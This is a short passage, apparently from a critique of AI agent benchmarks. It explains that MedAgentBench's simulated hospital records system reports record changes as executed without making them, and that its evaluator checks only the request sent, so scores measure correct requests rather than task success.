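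The consequences are greater in MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's patient records. When an agent submits a change to a record, the software replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code makes the change. The MedAgentBench paper documents this simplification, but the agent is not told about it. The evaluator checks the content of the request, not the record. The score therefore shows only whether the agent sent the right request, although it looks like a measure of task success.
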